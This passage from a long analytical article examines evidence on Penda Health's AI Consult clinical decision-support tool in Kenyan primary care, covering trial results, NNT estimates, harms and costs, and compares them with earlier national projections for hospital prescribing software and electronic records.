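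Reductions like Penda's are therefore likely to be smaller in a wider rollout. Pilots tend to happen where conditions suit them, and Korom and colleagues call Penda "a particularly strong setting" for digital health. It had kept electronic records since 2017, its clinicians had already used software prompts, and each clinic had its own laboratory and pharmacy. A clinic that keeps paper notes has no eligible visits until it switches to electronic records, and one without a laboratory cannot follow advice to order a test. The wider system will include many clinics like these.

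### Whether clinicians learn or tire

A projection for several years also depends on whether the effect grows or fades. The share of visits that began with a red alert about treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points among clinicians with the tool and stayed flat among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians avoided one important initial treatment error for every 7 to 10 patients before receiving any feedback from the software.

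That is lower than the NNT of 14 for the tool's whole effect on treatment, which is based on physicians' ratings, so the two NNTs must measure different things. Physicians probably would not have considered some of the avoided alerts errors. In other cases, clinicians without the tool may have corrected the mistake later in the visit. The learning is probably real, but the evidence for its size comes from the tool's own alerts, which clinicians had good reason to learn to avoid triggering.

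A system with high staff turnover would gain less from any such learning, because new clinicians would always be arriving untrained.

Alert fatigue works in the other direction, and it depends on thresholds that Penda tuned to its own clinics. In early tests, the model raised so many red alerts about missing patient history that Penda had to loosen the rule. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert by design, so in a clinic with a broken blood-pressure cuff or no thermometer, nearly every visit could begin with a pop-up that the clinician can do nothing about. Even at Penda, some clinicians complained of fatigue, of advice that ignored which drugs were available locally, and of red alerts for injections when the notes already explained that the patient was vomiting.

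### The range to expect at a new site

Results varied widely in older decision-support trials. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management*, which covers trials published up to January 2010, reports that the software improved the process of care in 22 of 35 studies. This included 82% of studies of alerts and reminders, 64% of those on drug-dosing tools and 38% of those on another group of management tools. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management* reports improvement in 52% of 48 trials. Both reviews counted a trial as a success if at least half of its relevant outcomes improved significantly, so a small trial of a useful tool could easily count as a failure. Both also predate language models, though many of the obstacles, such as getting clinicians to act on advice, are the same.

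Tools like AI Consult have been tested in only a few studies, and the results are already mixed. In Kano, the advice lowered the share of plans with any error by 0.9 percentage points from 64%, a relative reduction of about 1%. In an opinion piece, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026), the Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu noted that even two studies of AI Consult had given different results, and warned against "premature celebration". Much of that difference is due to the studies measuring different outcomes, since the later one followed patients.

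A prediction interval is the standard way to express this variation for a site that has not yet tried the tool. Researchers first combine the trials in a random-effects analysis. As *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* explains, this treats the true effect at each site as a draw from a distribution with its own mean and spread. A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the mean. The prediction interval adds the spread:

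prediction interval = average effect ± t × √(between-site variance + standard error²)

The multiplier t depends on the number of trials and is about 2.3 for ten. Suppose ten trials of a decision-support tool give an average relative reduction in errors of 12%, with a standard error of 3 points, and the true effects vary across sites with a standard deviation of 8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 6% to 18%, and the prediction interval is −8% to 32%. The tool reduces errors on average, but errors could rise by 8% in a new group of clinics. Adding visits at the same ten sites would narrow the confidence interval a little and leave the prediction interval almost unchanged.

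Nobody can calculate a useful prediction interval for AI Consult yet, because the spread between clinic groups can't be estimated from one group. With three trials, the multiplier used to calculate the interval rises to 12.7, which makes the interval too wide to use. Cochrane warns that most of its reviews have too few studies to reliably investigate why results vary.

Korom and colleagues' interval of 6.9% to 24.2% describes Penda during seven weeks in 2025. A national projection that uses it as the range for other clinics assumes that the effect is the same everywhere. Error rates varied notably even among Penda's 15 clinics, which share one record system and one set of protocols.

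### Changing the model

A national programme will also use different software from what the researchers tested. Penda built AI Consult to work with any general-purpose language model. It chose GPT-4o because the model answered quickly, and found that clinicians valued speed more than the subtler answers of slower reasoning models. Much stronger models have appeared since.

A better model could improve on the 2025 result. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green tick for diagnosis, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those that ended with a green tick for treatment. Some of these are false alarms, but a better model should catch some of the rest. It could also help by making fewer bad suggestions. In Kano, about a third of the model's suggestions would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

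On the other hand, Penda set the line between yellow and red by giving GPT-4o written examples, and a different model may apply the same examples more strictly. If it marked a third more visits red, clinicians might start dismissing the pop-ups, so even a model with better judgement could have a smaller effect. Until someone measures the new version, its NNT could be higher or lower than the published one.

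A new clinic group could check part of this cheaply by first running the software for a few weeks in the "shadow mode" that Penda used for its comparison group, which logs alerts but hides them from clinicians. The logs would show how often the new model raises red alerts there, and physicians could rate a sample of the notes to get a local baseline on the same scale as Penda's. Uptake would remain unknown until clinicians could see the alerts, so the group would still need to give the tool to some of its clinicians first and compare them with the rest.

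## From errors averted to patients helped

The projections so far count visits in which a reviewer would find one fewer error. Estimating how many patients a tool spares from harm takes one more number, the share of averted errors that would have hurt someone:

NNT to spare one patient harm = NNT for errors ÷ share of averted errors that would have caused harm

If one in ten averted diagnostic errors would have caused harm, AI Consult's NNT of 18.1 to avert one error becomes 181 to avert one harm. This figure differs from the number needed to harm, which refers to harm that the tool itself causes.

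### How often a diagnostic error hurts the patient

For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (2021), Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues had pairs of general practitioners review 2,057 consultations at 21 English practices. The reviewers read each patient's records from at least three months before the visit to at least nine months after it. They agreed that the clinician had missed a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 89 consultations (4.3%). They found that 33 of the 89 led to moderate or severe harm, such as prolonged distress or an avoidable hospital admission, and 47 led to mild harm, mostly inconvenience.

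Estimates from hospitals vary more. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients, and moderate or major harm in 35 of those 52. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7% of visits to American emergency departments involve a diagnostic error and 0.3% of patients suffer serious preventable harm, or about one patient seriously harmed for every 19 errors.

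*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) also gives an estimate, from Penda. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had asked an earlier version of AI Consult for advice. In 547 visits (37%), the doctors found a safety concern in the clinician's own first notes. They considered harm certain in 42 of these, moderately likely in 211, and unlikely or impossible in the rest. They were predicting harm from the notes, whereas the English reviewers could see what had happened to the patient.

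| Setting and type of harm | Share of errors | NNT of 18.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| English general practice, any harm | 90% | 20 |
| Hospital inpatients, moderate or major harm | 67% | 27 |
| Penda in 2024, harm at least moderately likely | 46% | 39 |
| English general practice, moderate or severe harm | 37% | 49 |
| Penda in 2024, harm certain | 7.7% | 240 |
| American emergency departments, serious harm | 5% | 340 |

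The high shares can't be right for the errors in Penda's projection. In the randomised trial of AI Consult, 2.0% of patients seen without the tool had a treatment failure, meaning unresolved symptoms, an unplanned escalation of care or a safety event within 14 days. If 37% of averted diagnostic errors would have caused moderate or severe harm, the tool's 5.5-point reduction in errors would spare about 2.0% of patients that harm, so it would have to prevent practically every treatment failure at Penda. Some harm appears after 14 days, but probably not enough to make the 37% plausible.

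The mismatch comes from different definitions of an error. Penda's raters found a diagnostic error in 34.5% of visits without the tool, eight times the English rate, so their errors must include many minor ones. The English reviewers also knew how each case had turned out, which makes harmful errors easier to spot than harmless ones.

The estimate is safer when the error rate and the share of errors that cause harm come from the same source. In the English practices, 1.6% of consultations (4.3% × 37%) were followed by moderate or severe harm from a diagnostic error. Preventing 16% of those cases would give an NNT of about 390. The same reduction in serious harm in American emergency departments would give an NNT of about 2,100. At Penda, preventing 16% of treatment failures would give an NNT of about 310, or 770 fewer failures a year across the 238,000 eligible visits.

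These figures assume that the averted errors are as dangerous as the ones that remain. The Penda figure also assumes that every treatment failure results from a diagnostic error, which is generous, because some patients fail to recover despite good care. The trial measured the effect on failures directly.

### The 2026 trial

The trial ran at all 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 52 clinicians to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system without it. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients. They left out 90 patients they could not follow up and 254 who had seen more than one clinician, so the main analysis covers 9,347.

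Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group they were in. A treatment failure could be a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed referral, a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each reported event and decided whether it was a failure and was related to the original complaint. A third physician settled any disagreement that discussion could not resolve. This outcome still involves judgement, but it is based on something that happened to the patient, so the length of the clinician's notes should affect it much less.

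Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). Before adjustment, that is 1.5 more failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, or a number needed to harm of about 650. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted estimate favours the tool, but the interval includes no effect and a small harm.

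### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw comparison favours the clinicians without the tool, and the adjusted one favours those with it. The likeliest reason is that the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. These are some of the most lopsided:

| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Patients with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
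| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |

Zimmerman supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool but 9% of the others. If Zimmerman's patients were sicker than average, or more willing to report problems by phone, the raw failure rate among patients seen with the tool would rise for reasons unrelated to the tool.

Two of these clinics illustrate this. Suppose, with invented failure rates, that treatment fails without the tool for 4% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline, and that the tool cuts both rates by a quarter, to 3% and 0.75%. With the actual patient numbers, there would be about 22 failures among the 986 patients seen without the tool (2.2%) and 33 among the 1,178 seen with it (2.8%). The tool would look harmful overall even though it helped at both clinics, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

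The adjusted analysis avoids the problem by giving each clinic and each clinician their own baseline failure rate. It is the better guide to the tool's effect, but it is based on only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic and two per clinician. The adjustment moves the odds ratio from 1.08 to 0.77, so it matters as much as the tool's estimated effect.

Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. It does this because most clinics had too few failures for a reliable estimate on their own. At Kawangware, for example, a 2% failure rate would produce less than one failure among the 24 patients seen without the tool. Most clinics' estimates would therefore point in the same direction as the average, whatever their own data showed.

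Public accounts of the trial have reported one result or the other. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw treatment failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but not the higher raw rate with the tool.

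### Treatment failures per year

Agweyu and colleagues also used their model to estimate an absolute effect of 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The last column applies each figure to Penda's 238,000 eligible visits a year.

| Basis | Change per 1,000 patients | NNT | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 1.5 more | number needed to harm 650 | 370 more |
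| Model, central estimate | 5 fewer | 200 | 1,200 fewer |
| Model, favourable end | 13 fewer | 77 | 3,100 fewer |
| Model, unfavourable end | 1 more | number needed to harm 1,000 | 240 more |

In Altman's notation, the model's result is NNTB 200 (NNTH 1,000 to ∞ to NNTB 77). Even at the favourable end of this interval, the tool would prevent a treatment failure in far fewer visits a year than the 13,200 in which it would avert a diagnostic error. At the central estimate, clinicians using the tool would avert about 11 diagnostic errors for every treatment failure they prevent.

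The central estimate may still be too optimistic. An odds ratio of 0.77 means about 23% fewer treatment failures, but the physicians' ratings in the 2025 study showed only 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For failures to fall by more than errors, the averted errors would have to be worse than average, which they could be because red alerts are meant for serious problems. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since a true reduction of 13% to 16% would be well within the trial's interval.

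Several features of the trial could instead have narrowed the gap between the groups. Clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics and could have shared ideas. A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool, which affected 45 visits. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, so if the new randomisation ignored the old groups, many clinicians without the tool had just spent eleven weeks using it and may have kept habits they learned from it.

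Agweyu and colleagues also added no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas the 2025 study used coaching and rankings. Their result may therefore be closer to what an ordinary installation would achieve.

### Why the trial could miss a modest benefit

Agweyu and colleagues sized the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A halving is a very large effect for software that gives advice. A tool that removed 16% of failures would lower the rate from 2.0% to 1.7%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 80,000 patients, more than eight times as many as the trial had. This estimate uses the standard sample-size formula and the trial's allowance for clustering.

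The trial was too small mainly because its investigators had planned for a much bigger effect. They write that failures were rarer than anticipated, which limited the trial's precision, but the 2.0% failure rate in the comparison group is exactly what their calculation assumed.

Hospitalisation and death are rarer still. They occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.30 to 1.94). These data are compatible with the tool preventing most of these events or nearly doubling them. Two outside academics calculated that detecting a modest effect on them would need more than 100,000 patients, and the trial's leaders decided not to extend the trial. Michigan Public quotes a figure of about 139,000 from Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors.

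An underpowered study might not detect a real benefit, but its lack of power isn't evidence that the benefit exists. The data would look much the same if the tool had no effect on patients.

### Better notes, much the same treatment

The trial's physician panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the note. This supports the 2025 finding that physicians reading the notes see an improvement.

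The trial also measured several specific decisions, and there the improvement mostly disappears:

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who got antibiotics | 79% | 76% |
| Patients with a fever whose antibiotic treatment was correct, including none when none was needed | 46% | 42% |
| Antimalarial prescriptions given after a negative test or no test | 24% | 20% |
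| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| New blood-pressure patients who started treatment | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Assessed young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 36% | 38% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Some of the groups were tiny, and with about 30 antimalarial prescriptions on each side, the malaria figures are almost uninformative. The blood-pressure figures are more informative because they cover about 2,800 adults in each group, and they show no sign that the tool helped clinicians find more cases. Abaluck and colleagues likewise found that physicians in Kano who had examined the patients saw little of the improvement reported by physicians reading notes.

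Clinicians using the tool classified 50% of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% without it, a significant difference that at first seems unfavorable to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes, which would move them out of the "at risk" group. Testing and treatment rates were similar with and without the tool.

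Clinicians also underused the good advice. The panel judged 92% of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only about a fifth of the alerts in full. The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. The benefit might therefore increase if clinicians followed more of the advice, although the trial can't show by how much.

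### What patients reported in 2025

Penda routinely phones consenting patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better. In the 2025 study by Korom and colleagues, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen without it. The 0.5-point difference gives an NNT of 200, the same as the trial's central estimate and just as uncertain. A rough interval runs from an NNT of about 90 through infinity to a number needed to harm of about 790.

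The match is limited evidence because Penda reached only about 39% of the patients, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't. Korom and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. Other outcomes barely differed. Patients made unplanned returns to Penda after 6.0% of visits with the tool and 6.2% without it, and 3.0% and 2.9% of patients, respectively, went to another clinic on their own.

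Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients were less likely to look for care elsewhere when a physician had rated their medication inappropriate (7.9%) than when the physician had rated all of it appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had received the medicines they needed. A tool that leads clinicians to withhold unnecessary antibiotics could therefore cause a few dissatisfied patients to return to a clinic for the same illness, which could count as a failure in a study that measures return visits.

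Both studies would miss some benefits of better prescribing, such as fewer side effects in later weeks and less antibiotic resistance, and most benefits of finding a slow-moving disease early. Michigan Public describes a case in which a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, where she heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy would probably have recovered from his cold within 14 days and been counted as a success.

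### Harm from the tool's advice

The trial's panel judged 4.2% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate, and about a quarter of these were plainly so. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

By a standard rule of thumb, an event that doesn't occur among n patients could still have a true rate as high as about 3 ÷ n. With 4,693 patients seen with the tool, up to one in 1,560 could suffer a serious event because of its advice, or about 150 a year across Penda's eligible visits. The true number may well be zero, but the trial can't rule out more than 100 a year. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference doesn't prove the tool is safe.

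The 2024 review of the earlier version found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 responses (7.8%). Clinicians adopted 67 of these (58%) fully or in part. They acted on good advice less often, in 22% of the cases where it could have reduced a risk.

In total, the advice made 118 visits safer and 67 riskier, a net gain of 51. It made one visit in 12 safer and one in 22 riskier, for a net NNT of 29.

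The contrast between 58% and 22% may exaggerate how readily clinicians follow bad advice. When Agweyu and colleagues checked the 37 cases that reviewers had marked as major concerns, most were omissions, in which the model, for example, endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then kept the original plan would count as adopting harmful advice. One reviewer had marked 10 of the 37 cases.

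Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcome among patients whose clinicians had received harmful advice. If each of the 67 adopted recommendations had carried a one-in-ten chance of visible harm, we would expect about seven harmed patients. This is further evidence that most judged errors don't lead to detectable harm, whether the clinician or the software makes them, and that most of the errors the tool averts wouldn't have done so either.

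The 2025 study relied on staff to report safety problems, and they filed 12 reports in about 40,000 visits, seven of them for patients seen with the tool. Korom and colleagues found no case in which its advice had created a new risk. In six cases, three in each group, they judged that following the alerts could have prevented the lapse or reduced the harm. Two of these patients died:

- A young adult with chest pain saw a clinician without the tool. The software had raised several red alerts in the background, but nobody could see them.
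- An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saw a clinician who had the tool, during the induction month, when red alerts did not appear reliably.

These cases show how the tool might save a life, but we can't use them to estimate how often it would. Voluntary reports miss many events, and the reviewers knew the outcome of each case when they judged whether an alert could have changed it.

### Time and money per error averted

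The 2025 visits took a median of 3.4 minutes longer with the tool. Multiplying the extra minutes or the model's cost by an NNT gives the price of one averted event:

| Resource per visit | One diagnostic error averted (18.1 visits) | One treatment failure averted (200 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 extra minutes | 62 minutes | 11.4 hours |
| $0.04 for the model | $0.72 | $8 |

At the 2025 pace, averting one diagnostic error took about as much clinician time as five ordinary visits. Over 238,000 visits, the extra minutes add up to about 13,600 hours a year, the work of roughly seven full-time clinicians. In a clinic with a queue, that time comes from other patients, and an NNT doesn't count any harm caused by their longer wait.

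The trial found much less added time, since the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. A statistical test still suggested that visits with the tool were slightly longer, by a minute at most. If each visit took one extra minute, clinicians would spend 18 more minutes per diagnostic error averted and 3.3 more hours per treatment failure averted. Part of the 2025 increase in visit length may have come from Penda's push for clinicians to write notes during the visit, which would make visits longer without adding much to the working day.

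Running the model for Penda's eligible visits would cost about $9,500 a year. The four cents do not cover building the software, connecting it to the records, securing it or monitoring it. The right-hand column is also only as reliable as the NNT of 200, and its figures would not hold if the tool prevents no treatment failures.

The trial found one possible saving. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool (interval 4 to 25 cents), which is more than the model cost. Agweyu and colleagues compared many categories of medication after seeing the main results, without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this could be a chance finding. The saving may also go to patients and insurers while the clinic pays for the software.

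### How the researchers and their critics read the results

Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham announcement. His co-author Alastair Denniston argued that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. They expect that the tool might do more in clinics with weaker care than Penda's, and that newer models would perform better. These expectations are plausible, but the trial didn't test them.

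Their argument that better decisions will eventually help patients relies on the improved notes. A sceptic can reply that the tool could influence the notes most directly, while treatment decisions and patient outcomes changed little. The trial can't settle this, because a real improvement in treatment or outcomes might be too small to detect in 9,347 patients.

The people closest to the project also have reasons to favour it. Mateen is chief AI officer at PATH, the global health organisation that sponsored the trial. He told Michigan Public that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for AI Consult but had no role in the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded.

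Outside experts differ more on what should come next than on the result. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician and data scientist, praised the trial for going beyond simulated tests. He thinks AI could help most by giving more people timely access to care, which the trial did not study. Okumu, the Kenyan surgeon who urged caution after the 2025 study, worries that bad advice could lead to grave errors and wants oversight to continue even after regulators approve a tool. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

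## What became of earlier national projections for health software

Researchers were multiplying error rates by national volumes long before language models, and some of their projections are old enough to check. The best documented are about computerised prescribing in American hospitals. Doctors type medication orders into a computer instead of writing them on paper, and the software can warn them about allergies, overdoses and dangerous combinations. This software is older than AI Consult and runs on fixed rules, but its supporters also measured it by the errors it averted.

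### Half a million prescribing errors, or 17 million

The Leapfrog Group, which campaigns for safer American hospitals, estimated that computerised prescribing in every non-rural hospital would avert about 522,000 serious medication errors a year. *Leapfrog Group outlines what is acceptable* (2001) reports that the group's researchers counted the patients in metropolitan hospitals without the system, estimated their baseline risk of a serious error, and applied a reduction of 55%. This implies a baseline of about 950,000 serious errors a year.

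The 55% came from two trials at a single teaching hospital. Leapfrog chose the more cautious result and admitted that readers might doubt whether it applied nationwide. Fewer than 2% of hospitals had such a system and required doctors to use it, so nearly all of the benefit was still to come. Leapfrog did not estimate the deaths averted, but said the systems would prevent over 500 deaths a year if 0.1% of the errors were fatal, and over 5,000 if 1% were.

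Radley, Wasserman and colleagues (2013), in *Reduction in medication errors in hospitals due to adoption of computerized provider*, asked how many errors the software was already averting in 2008. They multiplied four inputs:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders per year | 1.76 billion | Surveys of hospitals and their pharmacies |
| Share of orders entered by computer | 26.1% | Survey of hospitals |
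| Errors per order without the software | 0.079 | Nine published studies |
| Relative reduction in errors | 48% | The same nine studies |
| **Errors averted per year** | **17.4 million** | |

The projection's bounds run from 0.09 million to 27.1 million. Most of that range must come from uncertainty in the baseline error rate, because setting adoption and the effect to their lowest published values (16.0% and 41%) only lowers the total to 9.1 million, and the number of orders is known too precisely to explain the rest.

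The baseline error rate varied widely across the nine studies, from 434 errors per 1,000 orders in an intensive care unit to about 3 per 1,000 in the two studies that covered whole hospitals. Those two studies supplied 99% of the orders studied before the software arrived, but the pooling method gave the small studies far more weight than their share of the orders. At 3 errors per 1,000 orders, the same calculation gives about 660,000 averted errors instead of 17.4 million. The true figure may well be higher than 660,000, because researchers who cover a whole hospital probably look less closely at each order. In either case, the projection depends more on how closely researchers looked for errors than on how well the software works.

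Radley and colleagues also projected that the software could avert as many as 104 million errors a year if every hospital used it for every order. Their central inputs give only 67 million, which is 48% of the roughly 139 million errors expected in 1.76 billion orders. The 104 million seems to come from scaling up the upper bound of 27.1 million, although the paper presents it next to the central estimate.

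Even 67 million is more than 100 times Leapfrog's 522,000. The main reason for the gap is that Leapfrog counted only serious errors, while some of the nine studies included mistakes that hospital staff caught before they reached the patient. Leapfrog also left out rural hospitals.

The software also caused errors. In one study that Radley and colleagues excluded because it relied on voluntary reports, the types of error seen before the system was introduced fell by 65%, but 117 of the 164 errors reported afterwards involved the system. For example, doctors picked the wrong drug or dose from a menu, or entered an order for the wrong patient. Including that study would have lowered the estimated national reduction in errors from 12.5% to 9.2%.

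### What the installed systems caught

Leapfrog has since tested how many dangerous orders hospital systems stop. A hospital enters fictitious patients into its own records, and a clinician then orders drugs that would harm them. Experts took almost all of these orders from real cases in which patients had been injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that trigger a warning or a block. The test also includes some harmless orders, and hospitals are disqualified if their systems raise too many alerts on them.

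*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so the systems still let about a third of the dangerous orders through. Hospitals volunteer for the test, and Classen and colleagues suspect that hospitals that don't take part would do worse.

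These scores can't be compared directly with Leapfrog's 55%, which was a reduction in errors. The scores don't depend on whether doctors heed the warnings, so they probably overstate how many errors the alerts prevent. But the software also prevents some errors without any alert, such as those caused by misread handwriting.

The average combines very different results for easy and difficult checks. By 2018 the systems caught 98.4% of orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic, but only 33.2% of orders for drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis. The second kind of check is closer to what AI Consult does, because it requires the software to relate the prescription to the rest of the record.

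Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* that hospitals using Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug rules, scored much lower on average than the product itself. Medi-Span scored 94% on the test with every alert switched on. On the same categories of order, 358 hospitals that had bought it averaged 61.1% in 2017, 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019. Their 2018 scores ranged from 24% to 100%.

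| Type of dangerous order | All alerts on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong for the diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Dangerous combination of drugs | 100% | 78% |
| Potentially fatal order | 100% | 81% |
| All orders | 94% | 66% |

The brand of record system explained almost none of the variation between hospitals, so Co and colleagues attribute the differences to how each hospital configured the alerts. Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in attributing the differences to hospitals. But hospitals do choose which alerts to show, and they have good reason to hide some to reduce alert fatigue.

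Leapfrog's standard has changed little since 2001, when it asked hospitals to show that their systems intercepted at least 50% of common serious prescribing errors. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), the threshold is now 60%, and staff must enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders by computer. A hospital can therefore meet the standard with a system that misses 40% of dangerous orders.

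### RAND's $81 billion

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published the most influential of these forecasts in 2005. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* estimated that electronic records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues collected published savings, scaled them to other hospitals and practices by size, and assumed that 90% of providers would adopt the systems within 15 years.

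About $77 billion of the total came from efficiency, including $34.7 billion from shorter hospital stays and $13.7 billion from nurses' time. The rest of the total came from preventing injuries caused by drugs. For outpatients, Hillestad and colleagues started with 8 million such injuries a year, judged a third to a half of them preventable, and assumed that computerised prescribing would avoid about two thirds of the preventable ones. That gives 1.8 to 2.7 million injuries avoided, and they settled on 2 million. They valued each at $1,000 to $2,000, for a saving of $3.5 billion a year.

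The weakest step was that Hillestad and colleagues left studies that found no savings out of their estimate of the effect, assuming that these results probably reflected poor or unfinished implementation. Suppose half of all hospitals save 10% with a new system and the other half save nothing. The average saving is 5%, but forecasters who assume the second half didn't implement the system properly will use 10%, which doubles the projected national savings.

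Hillestad and colleagues did say that they were estimating potential savings, not predicting them. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, thought this made the number unsuitable for judging policy. Hagen and Richmond (2008), in *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*, its report on the subject, made three objections:

- The forecast assumed that health care would change to suit the technology, although the payment system discouraged this. A doctor who runs tests in the office, for example, loses income when better records reveal that a test is a duplicate.
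- It used only studies that found benefits.
- It compared future adoption with the level in 2004, so it credited the whole difference to new policy, including systems that providers would have bought anyway.

The distinction in the last objection also applies at Penda, where the total benefit of AI Consult differs from the benefit of extending it to the remaining clinicians. RAND's researchers replied that their paper had passed peer review and that its estimate was conservative because it left out other benefits. In *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office answered that it had never questioned the peer review, and that gaining the extra benefits would take much more than installing computers.

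RAND revisited the forecast in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information* (Kellermann and Jones, 2013), which reported that quality and efficiency were only marginally better, if at all, and that annual health spending had risen from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Only 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had even a basic electronic record. Most systems could not exchange data with each other, and few doctors liked them. RAND's accompanying press release, *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013), attributes the shortfall to slow adoption, poorly designed systems and providers who had not changed how they worked.

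Kellermann and Jones defended the original analysis, arguing that the savings should arrive once the conditions that Hillestad and colleagues had set out are met. But if every disappointing result is taken as evidence that the conditions weren't met, no result can count against the forecast. The growth in spending isn't a good test either. The forecast put savings at $59 billion in its tenth year, about 2% of a $2.8 trillion total, and spending could easily have grown by $800 billion with or without them.

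One condition, widespread adoption, was eventually met. Co and colleagues report that over 95% of hospitals and almost 90% of clinics installed electronic records after the government paid out more than $30 billion in incentives. Kellermann and Jones credit the 2005 forecast, whose figure was explicitly labelled as potential, with helping to energise the federal push for adoption.

Even the adoption rate depends on the definition. Hillestad and colleagues gave a rate of 15–20% of doctors' offices in 2005, including those that had signed a contract but not yet installed anything. Hagen and Richmond gave 12% of doctors for 2006, counting systems with most of the recommended functions. In 2008, Hillestad told the Senate Finance Committee that about 4% of doctors had systems with some of the supporting functions. A forecaster who started from 4% instead of 20% would see far more room for improvement.

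### The national count of errors

Some projections start instead with a national total of errors or harms and estimate what share a tool could remove, so any mistake in the total carries over into the projection.

The most prominent recent estimate is that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because of a missed or delayed diagnosis. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, calculated this total disease by disease. For stroke, they took 952,000 cases a year, estimated that clinicians initially miss 17.5% of them, and concluded that 9.8% of all stroke patients, or 94,000, suffer serious harm as a result. They did the same for 14 other vascular diseases, infections and cancers, added the remaining diseases in those three categories, and scaled up to cover all other diseases.

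Most of the disease-by-disease detail cancels out in the grand total, which is almost exactly the product of four numbers:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of dangerous vascular disease, infection and cancer per year | 13.7 million | Hospital records and cancer registries |
| Share missed or diagnosed late | 11.1% | 47 studies |
| These categories' share of all dangerous missed diagnoses | 58.5% (divide) | Earlier clinical studies |
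| Share of missed diagnoses that cause serious harm | 30.8% | Five studies with 1,216 errors |

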